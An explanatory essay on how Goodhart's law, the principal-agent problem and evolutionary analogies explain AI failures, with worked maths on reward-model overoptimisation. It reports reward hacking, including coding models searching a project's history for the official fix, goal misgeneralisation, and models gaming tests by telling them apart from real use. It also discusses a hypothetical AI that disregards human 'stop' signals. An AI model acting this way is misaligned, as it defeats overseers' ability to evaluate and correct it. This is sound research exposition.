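# Using Goodhart's law, the principal-agent problem and evolution to make AI failures credible

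## The failures that needed explaining, and what an analogy can do

Researchers who warn about failures of artificial intelligence (AI) have often explained them with ideas their listeners already trusted. Two came from economics: Goodhart's law, about measures that people turn into targets, and the principal-agent problem, about giving a task to someone with interests of their own. A third, from evolutionary biology, is the gap between what natural selection favoured in our ancestors and what people want. Each idea has a long history in its own field, but what it can establish about machines is a separate question.

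When people are warned about a failure that nobody has yet met, they have to accept an unfamiliar mechanism more or less on the speaker's word. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the resulting problem for policymakers the "evidence dilemma": officials who act early on thin evidence may impose measures that prove useless or unnecessary, and officials who wait may leave society unprepared. Five months later, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quoted the passage as one of its own foundations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) shows that the evidence is still uneven. It is robust for some harms, such as those from AI-generated media, but for risks from capabilities that do not exist yet, it depends on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Listeners have less to take on trust when a warning draws on an idea they already know. Someone who has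 watched a school teach to the test can follow a story about a machine that does something similar without taking a course in machine learning. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, describes this as the rapid transfer of information from a familiar domain to a new one.

### How a reward trains a model

Developers build a modern AI system as a network of simple processing units and let an algorithm set the strengths of the connections between them, called weights. When the network makes a mistake, the algorithm adjusts the weights to improve performance, so nobody writes out the system's behaviour line by line.

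In reinforcement learning, the system takes actions in some environment, a program scores the result, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions that lead to high scores more likely. This score is called the reward. In one version of the video game CoinRun, for instance, the system gets 10 for reaching a coin and 0 for everything else. When no program can compute the score, as with the helpfulness of an answer, developers collect human judgements and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Its prediction then serves as the reward.

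The reward is therefore a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to obtain it, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out. The reward is also not part of the system. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) stress that once training ends, the system's behavior depends on what its weights encode and no longer on the training objective. Many different settings of the weights can earn the same score.

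### Four ways to go wrong

Reward hacking means scoring well on a reward or test without doing what the designers wanted. Suppose a developer rewards a coding system for writing a sorting function that passes three tests, each with a fixed list and its correct order. A program that stores the three answers would pass every test without sorting anything. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of what happens when training rewards misbehaviour, applies the same criterion to coding tasks, where any way of passing the tests without solving the task counts as a hack.

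*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) documents this failure in leading coding models, which on hard problems often obtain the answer instead of deriving it. Even when Gui hardened the environment so that the answer could not leak, nearly every model looked for it, for example by searching the project's history for the official fix. Gui interprets this behaviour as a shortcut learned in training environments that did leak answers, not as a sign of intelligence.

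Goal misgeneralisation looks similar, but it can happen even when the reward is faultless. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) define it as a system staying capable in a new situation while appearing to pursue a different reward from the one it was trained on. They trained an agent (a program that acts) on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin. The agent dodged obstacles as well as before and ran to the end of the level, but often skipped the coin. Going right and getting the coin had earned identical scores throughout training, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

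The result is easy to overstate. In a follow-up experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in this way still picked up the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. A player who runs right will bump into many coins anyway, so the evidence for a wrong goal is how little the trained agent improved on the baseline. Langosco and colleagues also greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, a fix that works when the designers know which coincidence to remove from the training levels.

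This failure differs from an ordinary breakdown in that the system stays competent. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did little. When they swapped the expert for a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and collected negative reward, scoring worse than if it had done nothing. The paper also describes a language model that was shown ten worked examples, each with two unknown variables to ask about. When it was then given the sum 6 + 2, it asked the user, "What's 6?" More ability need not help, since, as *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes, a better planner with the wrong goal pursues that goal more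 competently.

The reward gives a rough way to tell reward hacking from goal misgeneralisation. A system that hacks its reward scores well without doing what its designers wanted, whereas in goal misgeneralisation the score falls too, although people will only notice this if they are still measuring it.

Inner misalignment means that a trained system pursues a goal different from the one its training rewarded. People use this term and "goal misgeneralisation" loosely, but Hubinger and colleagues meant something narrower, in which the network itself runs a search, weighing possible actions against an objective of its own. A bottle cap, they point out, keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, because its designer did the searching. In their maze example, the system is rewarded for reaching a door, and every door happens to be red during training. A system that searches for red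 things would score perfectly in training, but would go to the wrong objects if the doors were blue and other things were red. They use "inner alignment" for the task of making the system's own objective match the training objective, and "outer alignment" for the separate task of making the training objective match what the programmers intended.

Shah and colleagues, by contrast, say that their definition of goal misgeneralisation needs no internal representation of a goal, only behaviour that fits one. The difference affects what evidence is needed, because anyone can watch an agent run past a coin, but establishing what it is searching for requires looking inside it or making a further argument. The red doors were a thought experiment in 2019, and what Langosco and colleagues present as the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation came later, so the warning initially had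 to be made without them.

Delegation to a system one cannot fully check is the most ordinary of the four. A lawyer asks an AI system to summarise four hundred pages because she has no time to read them. She could catch a missing clause only by reading the pages herself. If her approval is also used to train the system, training will favour summaries that look complete, whether or not they are. Testing the system in advance helps less than one would hope. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations.

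These categories leak into one another. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists reward hacking, specification gaming, misgeneralisation and "goodharting" among many names for a similar underlying mechanism, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) observes that a badly specified goal and a badly generalised one can occur in the same system. Still, each borrowed idea has a natural partner:

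- Goodhart's law is the claim that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. Writers on AI use it to explain reward hacking, with the reward as the measure and training as the pressure on it.
- The principal-agent problem arises when a principal delegates a task to an agent who has interests and information of its own. It serves to explain delegation to systems that people cannot fully check.
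- Natural selection favours inclusive fitness, a measure of genetic success that counts an individual's effect on its own reproduction and, weighted by relatedness, on that of its relatives. Yet people care about food and love more than about their number of descendants, and writers use that gap to explain goal misgeneralisation and inner misalignment.

### Three jobs for an analogy

Walliser, Zwirn and Zwirn (2021), in *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme*, distinguish three functions of analogy. The didactic function is to give a simple picture of something complicated. The heuristic function is to suggest what to look for. If two things are alike and one has a certain property, we can check whether the other has it too. The argumentative function is to support the belief that the other does have it. Plainer names for the first and third functions are explanatory use and evidential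 use.

Speakers switch between these jobs, often without noticing. Hubinger and colleagues were more careful than most. In a footnote, they call their comparison with evolution "an evocative analogy" that explains the key concepts, and they do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. But they also say, in parentheses, that it is to some extent an existence proof. That is a modest evidential claim, because a single real case would show that the thing can happen.

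An analogy needs more than a list of similarities to serve as evidence. An apple is like a pear because it is a fruit, and like a tennis ball because it is round, but neither similarity is enough to show whether it will bounce. Walliser and colleagues argue that the inference requires a further premise linking the shared properties to the new one, and that confidence in the conclusion depends on confidence in that premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives a good example of an argument that lacks this premise. In 1785 Thomas Reid noted that other planets orbit the sun, turn on their axes and in several cases have moons, and concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think them inhabited. Reid was right about the similarities but had no reason to think that moons and rotation are linked to life.

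Reid's modest wording is typical, because an analogy is often meant only to get an idea taken seriously. Darwin wrote in 1860 that the analogy with domestic breeding made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", enough to justify testing it against the facts. An analogy used to direct a search can also mislead it. Nineteenth-century physicists who thought of atoms as tuning forks looked for musical patterns in the light that atoms emit, but quantum theory later explained that light in an entirely different way. An analogy can also become entrenched when researchers keep constructing data that conform to it.

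### Sorting the likenesses

The philosopher Mary Hesse's work on analogy offers a way to keep track of all this, using terms Keynes introduced in 1921. The positive analogy is what two things share, the negative analogy is what they don't share, and the neutral analogy is what nobody has settled yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* illustrates the division with the old picture of a gas as billiard balls. Balls and molecules both have mass, which is part of the positive analogy, but only balls have colours, which is part of the negative. Whether balls and molecules have the same cross section in collisions was an open question, so it belonged to the neutral analogy and gave physicists something to investigate.

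Further research should show which side each neutral item belongs on, and the results can count against the model. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Bohr's model of the atom, which worked for hydrogen but failed for atoms with more than one electron.

Predictions about AI belong to the neutral part of the analogy, where we don't yet know whether the likeness holds. We know that people optimise for proxies and that training pushes a model towards higher reward. We don't know whether a far more capable system will go wrong in the way the comparison suggests, and known similarities can't settle that by themselves, however many there are. A difference counts against the comparison only if it bears on the conclusion. The colour of billiard balls, for example, doesn't matter when they are used as a model for gases.

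Philosophers disagree about whether an analogy can ever confirm anything. Hesse thought it could raise the probability of a hypothesis if the two things share actual features and not just the same abstract structure. Paul Bartha disagrees, because the facts that make up the analogy were already known, so noticing the resemblance adds no evidence. He thinks an analogy can at most justify giving the hypothesis a starting probability that is not negligible. A central banker who has known Goodhart's law for thirty years learns nothing about neural networks when a speaker mentions it, but she may reasonably stop treating the speaker's claim as too odd to examine. That helps a lot when people tend to ignore a warning, though they still have to examine the claim itself.

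### What analogies do in policy argument

People debating AI policy often compare AI to nuclear weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. Critics of the comparison can point to several differences. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. Software is also hard to detect, private companies do much of the research, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about AI's dangers.

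Hatz accepts the differences but argues that critics overlook uses of the analogy that do not depend on close similarity. The analogy offers concepts that can be adapted to AI. One group of scholars, for example, reworked mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects. The analogy also offers cautionary lessons, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance. And it widens the range of proposals that people will discuss, since statesmen once seriously considered giving up national control of the bomb. Cautionary lessons can also come from the differences. Scholars who examined an "IAEA for AI", modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, learned a good deal by working out why inspection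 methods built for nuclear materials would struggle with software.

This defence is fair but limited. Hatz selected works that engage with a nuclear case and make recommendations for AI, so the review shows how scholars use the comparison once they have found it worth pursuing, but not whether it influenced any policymakers. The functions Hatz defends are also mostly explanatory and heuristic. A cautionary tale about treaties can be useful even if the two cases differ in many ways, but one relevant difference between natural selection and the training of a network might invalidate the inference that training will give a machine goals its designers never rewarded.

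## Goodhart's law: from monetary targets to reward models

Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, an economist who joined the Bank of England in 1968. British economists were then arguing about whether the demand for money, meaning how much money people and firms will hold at given incomes and interest rates, was predictable. Monetarists, led by Milton Friedman, believed the relationship between money holdings, incomes and interest rates was stable, which would let a central bank steer incomes and inflation through the quantity of money. Goodhart recalls in his memoir *Whither Now?* (1997) that the Bank assigned him to check this against British data. In 1970 he reported that the relationship was fairly stable for both a narrow measure of money, M1, and a broad one, £M3, which included interest-bearing deposits.

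The Bank then used his result in making policy. The authorities had kept direct controls on bank lending more or less continuously since 1939, and a predictable demand for money suggested that they could use interest rates to restrain lending instead. They removed the controls in 1971. Over the next two years broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, and Goodhart writes that his equation "broke down within a couple of years of being estimated". Critics blamed lax policy. Goodhart thought the reform itself explained much of what happened, because banks, now free to compete for deposits, offered such high rates that some customers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it straight back. The equation for M1, which the Bank had not chosen as its main measure, remained stable.

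Other countries had similar trouble in those years, and the equation that failed worst was almost always the one for the measure the central bank preferred. In a footnote to his paper for a 1975 Reserve Bank of Australia conference, Goodhart jokingly turned this pattern into "Goodhart's law", the law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it to control something.

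In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a post on a central-banking blog, Goodhart describes the line as a throwaway that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. An oil shock, a jump in inflation and a property boom had also muddied the observations by hitting at about the same time. Those shocks would explain why equations failed in general, but not why the ones chosen for targeting failed worst. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a 1986 Reserve Bank of Australia paper, cites later work that found a similar contrast between targeted and untargeted measures in each of a range of developed economies, which suggests that people were responding to the targeting.

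### Campbell, Lucas and the wording most people quote

The psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar claim about social statistics, arguably before Goodhart, as Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) note in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Campbell held that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. The claim about distorting the process goes further than Goodhart's. For example, when a school teaches to the test, its scores become misleading and its teaching may also get worse.

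Robert Lucas's 1976 critique supplied the economic reasoning that Goodhart's footnote lacked. Economists used estimates of how people had behaved under one policy to predict the effects of another. But people adapt to the policy, so a relationship that held under the old rules may not hold under the new ones. In *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart treats this as the core of his law and adds that the authorities adapt too. They want to show that they met the target they set, so they may change their own behaviour or overlook manipulation by the people they regulate.

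The famous wording came from outside economics. In 1996 Keith Hoskin, writing about accountability, stated the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". In *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern restated it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes students less well the more it is expected.

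Strathern's sentence is easier to remember than Goodhart's and applies more widely. Goodhart was writing about a government trying to use a statistical relationship for control. Strathern's version doesn't depend on either, so it applies equally well to exam grades, hospital statistics and a machine's reward. Both versions imply that the measure will stop being informative, but not that the thing people wanted will get worse, which people who write about AI often want to claim.

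### The move into AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, combined Goodhart's law with a result from decision analysis in *Goodhart's Curse*, an undated encyclopedia-style article on Arbital. He starts with an auction for an item worth $10 to everyone, where each bidder bids $10 plus or minus a random error. The bids are right on average, but the winner probably guessed too high.

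The same thing happens when one person chooses among options using imperfect estimates, which decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. Suppose five actions are each worth $10, and our estimates of them are typically off by about $2. Five others would each lose $20, and our estimates of those are typically off by $100. If we choose the action with the highest estimate, we'll pick a losing one roughly nine times in ten, because large errors produce the highest estimates.

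Goodhart's curse is the same problem applied to a machine's goals. People write down or train in a proxy for what they value, and a powerful system searches for whatever scores highest on it. The search tends to settle on options whose true value the proxy overstates, even if the system has no ill will. Yudkowsky expects the problem to grow with capability, because a system that searches more options will find smaller errors in the proxy.

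Yudkowsky argues that an obvious remedy, making the AI treat its stated goal as an uncertain estimate of what people want, still requires somebody to define what is being estimated. The uncertainty is meant to keep the AI cautious and willing to listen to objections. He imagines an AI that takes human values to be some function of human brains. While it knows little about brains, it treats people's protests as useful information. Later it scans a brain, works out exactly what the definition implies, and finds that the best outcome is to feed people heroin. A person shouting "stop" then gives it no new information, because it already knows what its definition implies, even though the definition is wrong.

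The story is speculative, and the article acknowledges that nobody has convincingly stated exactly when the curse applies. It includes a counterexample from Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in which choosing the highest proxy score is still the best strategy available.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues brought Goodhart's law to machine-learning researchers in a much more practical form. They credit it to "the economics literature" in their discussion of reward hacking. Their running example is an office cleaning robot. If its designers reward it for an environment free of messes, it might switch off its vision so that it finds none, or cover the mess with something it can't see through. They said they chose such modest examples because public discussion had dwelt on misspecified goals in superintelligent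 machines, which they thought could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". Goodhart's law suited this approach because one can state it without mentioning any future machine.

Garrabrant argued in a post at the end of 2017 that the law groups together at least four distinct mechanisms. MIRI's *New paper* (2018) describes how David Manheim then helped him turn the post into a paper. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. In their basic model, a "regulator" can't observe the goal directly, so it sets a threshold on the proxy and keeps only the cases that score above it. They think the importance of a Goodhart effect depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy, so they consider it especially important for AI.

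### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Regressional* Goodhart is the auction problem. A high score reflects both real quality and error, so anyone who selects for the score also selects for the error. If a reward model rates a thousand answers with some random inaccuracy, the top-rated answer probably ranks first partly by luck. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental type, since no inexact measure can avoid it. It may even have played some part in Goodhart's own example. Governments tended to choose the measure of money whose past relationship with incomes looked most stable, and it probably looked that way partly by luck.

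*Extremal* Goodhart happens when optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of answer length. Suppose longer answers are always better in the data used to train a reward model. The reward model learns to favour length, and optimisation then produces answers longer than any in the data, where further length no longer helps. They had seen something similar in other experiments, where optimised models wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

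*Causal* Goodhart can occur well inside the familiar range. If long answers are better only because informative answers tend to be long, length will predict quality quite reliably, but padding an answer won't make it more informative. Sometimes the intervention itself makes the measure less accurate. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills and builds so many that they change the wind.

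*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with goals of its own. An AI system that wanted something its developers did not, and knew how they tested it, could behave well in the tests, and the developers could then no longer infer from a good result how it behaves elsewhere. The story of the cobra bounty is another example. British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. Manheim and Garrabrant place Campbell's law closest to this type, and the banks and borrowers of 1972 seem to fit it too.

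Real cases often mix the types, and Manheim and Garrabrant say that their categories do not match what Goodhart, Campbell or Lucas originally discussed. Separating the types is still useful because they imply different outcomes as optimisation continues.

### The best of a thousand

The regressional type is simple enough to calculate. In one example, 1,000 candidate answers have true values drawn from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). A reward model's score for each answer is the true value plus an independent error from the same distribution.

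The variances add, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.414. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, so the best score will be about 3.24 × 1.414, or 4.58.

To find how much of that is real, we need the average true value of an answer with a given score. Gao and colleagues prove a general formula, and for this case it says:

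expected true value = score × (variance of true values) ÷ (variance of true values + variance of errors)

Both variances are 1, so on average half of the score is true value and half is error. The winning answer scores about 4.58, but its expected true value is about 2.29.

A developer who took the score at face value would expect twice what she got. She would still be right to choose that answer, since one picked at random would have an expected value of 0. If she searched a million answers instead, the best score would rise to about 6.88 and its expected true value to about 3.44. She would have a better answer, though it would fall further short of its score. If the scores were noisier, with errors spread three times as widely as the true values, the top-scoring of 1,000 answers would score just over 10 but be worth only about 1.

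With errors like these, a proxy overstates true quality, but optimising it harder never lowers that quality. Heavy-tailed errors, where huge mistakes are more common, can behave differently. If researchers see true quality fall as the proxy score rises, something beyond ordinary noise must be responsible.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tested for that decline by optimising a language model against a reward model. Asking people at every stage whether the answers were really improving would have taken an enormous number of judgements, particularly where the differences were small. So they used a synthetic setup in which another reward model, with 6 billion parameters, replaced the human judges. They called it the "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth.

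The gold model scored both answers in each pair, and the researchers always labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model from the GPT-3 family against a proxy and used the gold model to measure how true quality had changed.

They optimised the proxy using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes n answers, and the answer with the highest proxy score is used. This is crude but surprisingly effective. OpenAI's post *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that picking the best of 64 answers beat reinforcement learning for WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could browse the web.

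The researchers measured the amount of optimisation in nats of Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimised answers have moved from what the original model would have written. Keeping only the kind of answer that the original model produces once in 22,000 tries gives a divergence of about 10 nats. For best-of-n, the exact formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 6 nats for the best of 1,000 answers and about 10 for the best of 60,000.

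The gold score first rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that two simple curves described the gold score R well:

- for best-of-n, R = d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d)

In both, α describes how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β how strongly the losses then build up. Their values depend on the method, the size of the proxy reward model and the amount of data it was trained on. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the whole benefit of optimisation would be gone. The curve for reinforcement learning falls more slowly and returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak.

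The researchers also tested a prediction, which matters because it is easy to fit a curve to data one has already seen. They settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula still held.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" connects the curves to the four types. If ordinary noise were the only problem, the gold score should have kept rising with the proxy score, as it did in the worked example. Because it fell, the paper attributes the β term mostly to extremal Goodhart, where answers move outside the range the proxy was trained on. Regressional Goodhart appears as a smaller α, which means the gold score rises less than the proxy score would suggest from the start.

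Better proxies helped. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more training data improved gold scores, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The language model's size mattered less than one might expect. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, since it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This is weak evidence against Yudkowsky's expectation that more powerful systems will exploit proxies more severely, since the researchers compared only two sizes and the larger model did not necessarily search harder.

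They also tried a common safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In their setup, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, and it did not improve true quality at a given distance from the original model. They warn that this result could depend heavily on the training settings.

The experiment measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold model. The gold model can also differ from what people want, because it is a model of human judgements, which can themselves miss what people want. The experiment also leaves out adversarial Goodhart, because Gao and colleagues did not think their models were powerful enough to manipulate a proxy on purpose. They warned that the curves might break down for models that could.

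### What later work has changed

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports the same rise and fall across a wide range of environments, explains why it occurs, and uses that explanation to design new training methods.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation even in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons between answers, without a separate reward model. The formula from Gao and colleagues for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. The researchers measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers, so this experiment also used a machine in place of human judges.

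The formula itself has since had a rival. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of training data, but found that α and β followed it less neatly than they followed the size of the reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) puts data and optimisation into a single law, with M for the number of comparisons in the training data and K for the permitted KL divergence. Performance then grows roughly as

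√min(log M, K)

While K is below log M, up to a constant factor, more optimisation improves the answers. Beyond that point, further optimisation doesn't help unless there is more data. Because the limit grows with the logarithm of M, doubling the useful amount of optimisation requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies trained from models of 0.6 to 4 billion, the law explained between 97% and 99% of the variation.

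This formula levels off where the 2022 curves turn down. The two are less contradictory than they look, because the newer law began as an upper bound on what anyone can achieve with a given amount of data, and a careless optimiser can still do worse. The newer law does change the practical advice, which in 2022 was mostly to find the peak and stop there, by showing how much more data one would need to go further. It still relies on a gold model, so it doesn't measure the gap between the judge and what people want.

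### What outsiders got from the name

OpenAI's post opens with Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which readers can follow without having heard of KL divergence. It says that the law is "originally from economics" and that OpenAI has to grapple with it too. When the post then introduces the reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, readers already know what could go wrong. The post reports that in settings such as summarisation, OpenAI could typically use reinforcement learning to reach a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the original model before the true objective began to decline.

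The credit to economics is slightly misplaced. The sentence that OpenAI quotes is from Strathern's paper about universities, and Goodhart's own version concerned the demand for money. The name did have standing among economists, and by 1985 it had appeared in the title of an article in *The Review of Economics and Statistics*, *Money, Output and Goodhart's Law* (Evans, 1985). But Goodhart found it "slightly odd" that his public reputation should rest on a minor footnote. The experiments are much better evidence that reward models will fail than an economic law that rests on that footnote.

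Writers on AI could also use familiar cases. Bloom and Nesov's Alignment Forum wiki entry, *Goodhart's Law*, starts with a Soviet factory that made many tiny shoes because it was graded on the number it produced. Yudkowsky mentions accountants who arrange a bank's balance sheet to meet a capital requirement, and programmers whom IBM once paid by the line of code. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI (2020)* includes such cases in its subject because it deals with systems in which people and algorithms respond to the same metrics.

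School tests may be the most useful case, because nearly everyone has taken them and they can go wrong in more than one way. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a teacher who drills students in general test-taking skills. Two tests that used to give similar results about who was good at the subject will now give less similar ones, although the students may still have learned something. Changing the grades, by contrast, teaches the students nothing. A listener who sees the difference can ask whether training with a reward model has improved the answers or only the features that the reward model scores.

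Specialists still find Goodhart's law useful too. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses it as a frame and treats long-windedness, flattery, unfaithful reasoning and tampering with evaluators as different ways of exploiting the same gap between proxy and true reward. Most of the familiar stories, though, are about people who knew what the target was and worked around it. This is the only type of failure that Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to produce.

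## Where Goodhart's law is too loose for AI

Goodhart has since written about machine learning, and in his account people still do the gaming. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) imagine a statistician who derives a scoring formula from the records of people who had no reason to distort them. A lender, for example, might learn which facts about borrowers predict repayment. Once the formula is public, new applicants can alter their figures before they apply. This takes effort or money, so each applicant stops when a further change is no longer worth it.

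In the simplest case, each extra unit of some reported figure adds w points to the score, and altering the figure by an amount a costs ca²/2. Everyone then alters the figure by w/c, which raises every score by w²/c. Hennessy and Goodhart call this inflation "Goodhart bias". If c is 1, a weight of 0.5 inflates scores by 0.25 and a weight of 1 inflates them by 1, so doubling the weight quadruples the bias. When altering the figure is very costly, c is large and the bias is close to zero.

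The lender can repair the formula by working out how much altered figures will inflate scores and subtracting that amount from every score. Applicants keep altering their figures anyway, since anyone who stopped would lose points. Gamba and Hennesy (2024), in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, find that a lender can sometimes do best by encouraging manipulation when it is a single fixed step that borrowers either take or don't. If all the borrowers take the step, a simple downward adjustment makes the formula predict as well as it would if nobody could cheat, so it remains a good measure even though it has become a target.

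### Failure with nobody gaming the measure

A reward model has no public that changes its behavior in response to it. Gao and colleagues still saw true quality fall, even under best-of-n sampling, which only picks the output the reward model scores highest and doesn't train the model that produces the outputs.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a language model can answer a question in three ways. It gives the first and second answers 49% of the time each, and the third 2% of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone. The third answer scores extremely well on that feature. The rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64.

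Reward and quality correlate at about 0.88 across the answers the model normally gives, and most people would consider that excellent. But picking the answer with the highest reward gives the worst one, and average quality drops from 0.74 to 0.4. This happens without anyone responding to a policy or trying to fool anyone.

Of the four types of Goodhart effect, only the adversarial keeps the original mechanism in full. The causal type can keep part of it, because an intervention may change the behaviour that made the measure informative, but this can also happen without people, as with the windmill that alters the wind. The regressional and extremal types need only an imperfect measure and someone searching for high scores. Gao and colleagues attributed the failure they measured most carefully mainly to the extremal type, so it is not the failure Goodhart noticed at the Bank of England.

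The lender's correction depends on predicting how applicants will respond, so it doesn't transfer directly to a reward model, which has no applicants. But the idea of fitting a measure to the kind of data that optimisation will produce does carry over. Hennessy and Goodhart suggest rewriting the old records to look as they would have looked if the people in them had faced the new formula, and then fitting the formula to the rewritten records. Developers do something similar when they collect new human judgements of a model's latest answers and retrain the reward model on them.

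Gao and colleagues calculate that, if their curves keep the same shape from one round to the next, splitting the same amount of optimisation into more rounds would raise the final true score. The gain would grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The extra rounds would reduce the extremal part of the problem but not the regressional part.

### How large the errors can get

The popular wording of Goodhart's law doesn't specify when a measure will fail, or how badly. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show that both depend on how often the measure is wrong by an enormous amount. They write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the error, and examine what happens to G when they keep only the cases with higher and higher M.

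If errors follow a light-tailed distribution, such as a bell curve, errors many times the usual size almost never happen. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, such as a power law, they are uncommon but do happen. Earthquakes and fortunes roughly follow this second pattern, and the largest are far larger than the typical ones.

A small calculation based on this setup shows why the tail matters. Suppose a good answer is worth 1 and a poor one is worth 0, and we keep only answers that score above some threshold m. Under a power law, the good answer is likelier to pass than the poor one by a factor of

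(m / (m − 1))^(b − 1)

where b describes how quickly the tail thins out. As m grows, m and m − 1 become nearly the same, so the factor shrinks towards 1 and the good answer loses its advantage. The table compares a power law with b = 4, a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and an exponential distribution averaging 1, which lies between them.

| How many times likelier the good answer is to pass | Threshold 2 | Threshold 5 | Threshold 10 |
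|---|---|---|---|
| Bell-curve errors | 7 | 110 | 15,000 |
| Exponential errors | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power-law errors | 8 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

With bell-curve errors, stricter selection increasingly favours good answers. With exponential errors, their advantage stays the same, so further selection is useless but harmless, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the weak form of Goodhart's law. With power-law errors, stricter selection erodes the advantage until the answers that pass are no better than answers picked at random.

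El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "strong Goodhart's law" only for cases where scores and true values become negatively correlated among the top scorers. This can happen because a poor answer needs a bigger error than a good one to reach the threshold, and under a power law, the bigger the error an answer needs, the further it tends to overshoot. With b = 4 and a threshold of 10, good answers that pass score 14.5 on average and poor ones score 15.

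The point where harm begins also varies widely. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang gave the true values a fixed range and the errors a power law, harm began at roughly the top 1 in 256. When the true values also followed a power law, with the same ratio of noise to signal, it began at about 1 in 4 million. For the first kind of case, they suggest a rule of thumb under which a measure with a 0.99 correlation to the goal can safely select the top 14%, but no smaller group. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

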